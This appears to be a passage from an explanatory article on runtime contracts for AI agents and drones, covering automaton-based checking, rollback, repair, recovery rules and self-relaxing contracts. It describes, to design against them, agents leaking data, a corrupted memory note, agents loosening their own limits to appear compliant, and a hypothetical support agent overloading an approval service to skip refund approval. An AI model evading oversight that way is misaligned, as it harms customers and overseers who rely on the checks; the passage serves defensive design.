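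To check a contract, ContrAgent translates it into a finite automaton, the structure Gordon's rovers used for their plans. For the approval rule, one state means "not yet approved" and another means "approved", and each tool call either changes the state or leaves it as it is. The same contract can be used to block calls during operation or to evaluate recordings afterwards, and checking the same recording always produces the same result. On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found ContrAgent competitive with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other safeguards, and each check was orders of magnitude faster. ContrAgent can verify that someone approved a refund, but not whether the approval was sensible.

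### Missing evidence and changing versions

Song's method deals mainly with maintaining a contract over the agent's lifetime. Each rule has a permanent identifier, which tests and operating records refer to. When a company changes the agent's model or instructions, it can rerun the tests for every rule. An agent passes a test scenario only if it succeeds in every one of several trials. Song would set a separate pass mark for each scenario, because a new version might raise overall accuracy from 86% to 91% and still leak personal data more often.

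The method also distinguishes between missing evidence and evidence that something is absent. A database search that finds no outage is evidence that there is none, but if the database doesn't respond, the agent has no evidence either way, and Song's contracts require it to withhold a conclusion or pass the case to a person. The same distinction matters for a drone, because a failed range sensor and an open field can both produce a reading of "no obstacle". Song illustrates the method with two examples but hasn't tested it in a controlled experiment.

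### Responding to a violation

| Response | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe way to stop | The task remains unfinished, and a drone has to land first |
| Roll back | A stored version that met the contract | It doesn't undo actions, and the fault may return |
| Fall back | A simpler controller that works from the current state | Lower performance |
| Repair | Time, and a correction that works | The repair may fail or break something else |
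| Weaken the guarantee | An acceptable lower standard | It can make a violation look like compliance |

Stopping suits language-model agents better than drones, because a conversation can usually be paused until a person can step in. Ye and Tan suggest extending their contracts to specify when an agent needs human approval.

Rolling back takes little memory for a small network. A drone that saves a copy of its 10,000 four-byte weights every second stores 144 megabytes in an hour. The latest copy may already contain the fault, so the drone has to find one that still passes the checks. It should also pause learning, because the headwind that pushed a weight out of range will do so again. For language-model agents, Song recommends rolling back instructions, tools, knowledge sources and policies together, since old instructions may not work with a new tool. The engineer also has to check the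 agent's memory, or the false note about refunds could survive the rollback.

Repair can mean moving a network's weights back into a certified box, but for a language model it usually means asking for a new answer. In Bhardwaj's 12-turn conversations, asking again restored compliance every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. A contract therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and specify what happens if they fail. Bhardwaj's recovery rules can give the agent new instructions, then reduce its autonomy, then refer the problem to a person, and finally end the session. By default, though, the software only reports violations, and its users have to write the corrections themselves.

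A repair can also cause problems for other agents. In one of Bhardwaj's test cases, three agents process a loan application in sequence. The second agent corrects an error by asking for the applicant's data again, but the new data no longer satisfies the third agent's precondition. One condition for combining contracts is therefore that the next agent's precondition still holds after any recovery.

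None of these repairs helps once an agent has paid out money or revealed private data, so hard constraints on such actions need to be checked before the agent acts.

### Should a contract ever relax itself?

In an adaptive contract, a weakening operator replaces a guarantee with a looser one when the agent can no longer meet the original. For example, if fog cuts a drone's speed limit from 7.3 to 3.4 m/s, a ten-minute route takes more than 21 minutes. The drone could then keep its flight time within 10% of normal only by flying too fast to stop in time. The contract could allow longer flights in fog and leave the speed and braking clauses unchanged.

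Some researchers object that a system must never relax its own limits. An agent that can relax its limits whenever it violates them will always appear to comply, and a series of small relaxations can remove a limit altogether. An attacker could also trigger a relaxation. *AgentBound*, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), avoids these problems by making the limits immutable policies that the agent's owner defines and cryptographically signs.

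The objection applies to contracts that adjust p, δ and k according to the agent's past compliance, which Bhardwaj suggests for future work. If an agent often needs five steps to recover and the contract raises k from 3 to 5, those recoveries are no longer recorded as violations, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Weakening a contract is much less objectionable when the engineer sets the lower standard at design time. Meyer's rule forbids replacing a contract with one that guarantees less, but a contract that lists one standard for clear air and another for fog never needs replacing. Its users can plan for the lower standard, and the engineer can test both before take-off. If the drone decides in flight that 5 m/s is acceptable in fog, it is relying on a limit that nobody has checked.

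Even a fixed rule for weakening the contract is unsafe if the agent can trigger it. Suppose a support agent may issue small refunds without approval whenever the approval service is down. If the agent can overload that service with requests, it can remove the approval requirement for those refunds itself. By contrast, in Song's example of an agent that approves product reviews, every review stays pending while the policy service is unavailable, so an outage can delay publication without letting any review bypass the policy.
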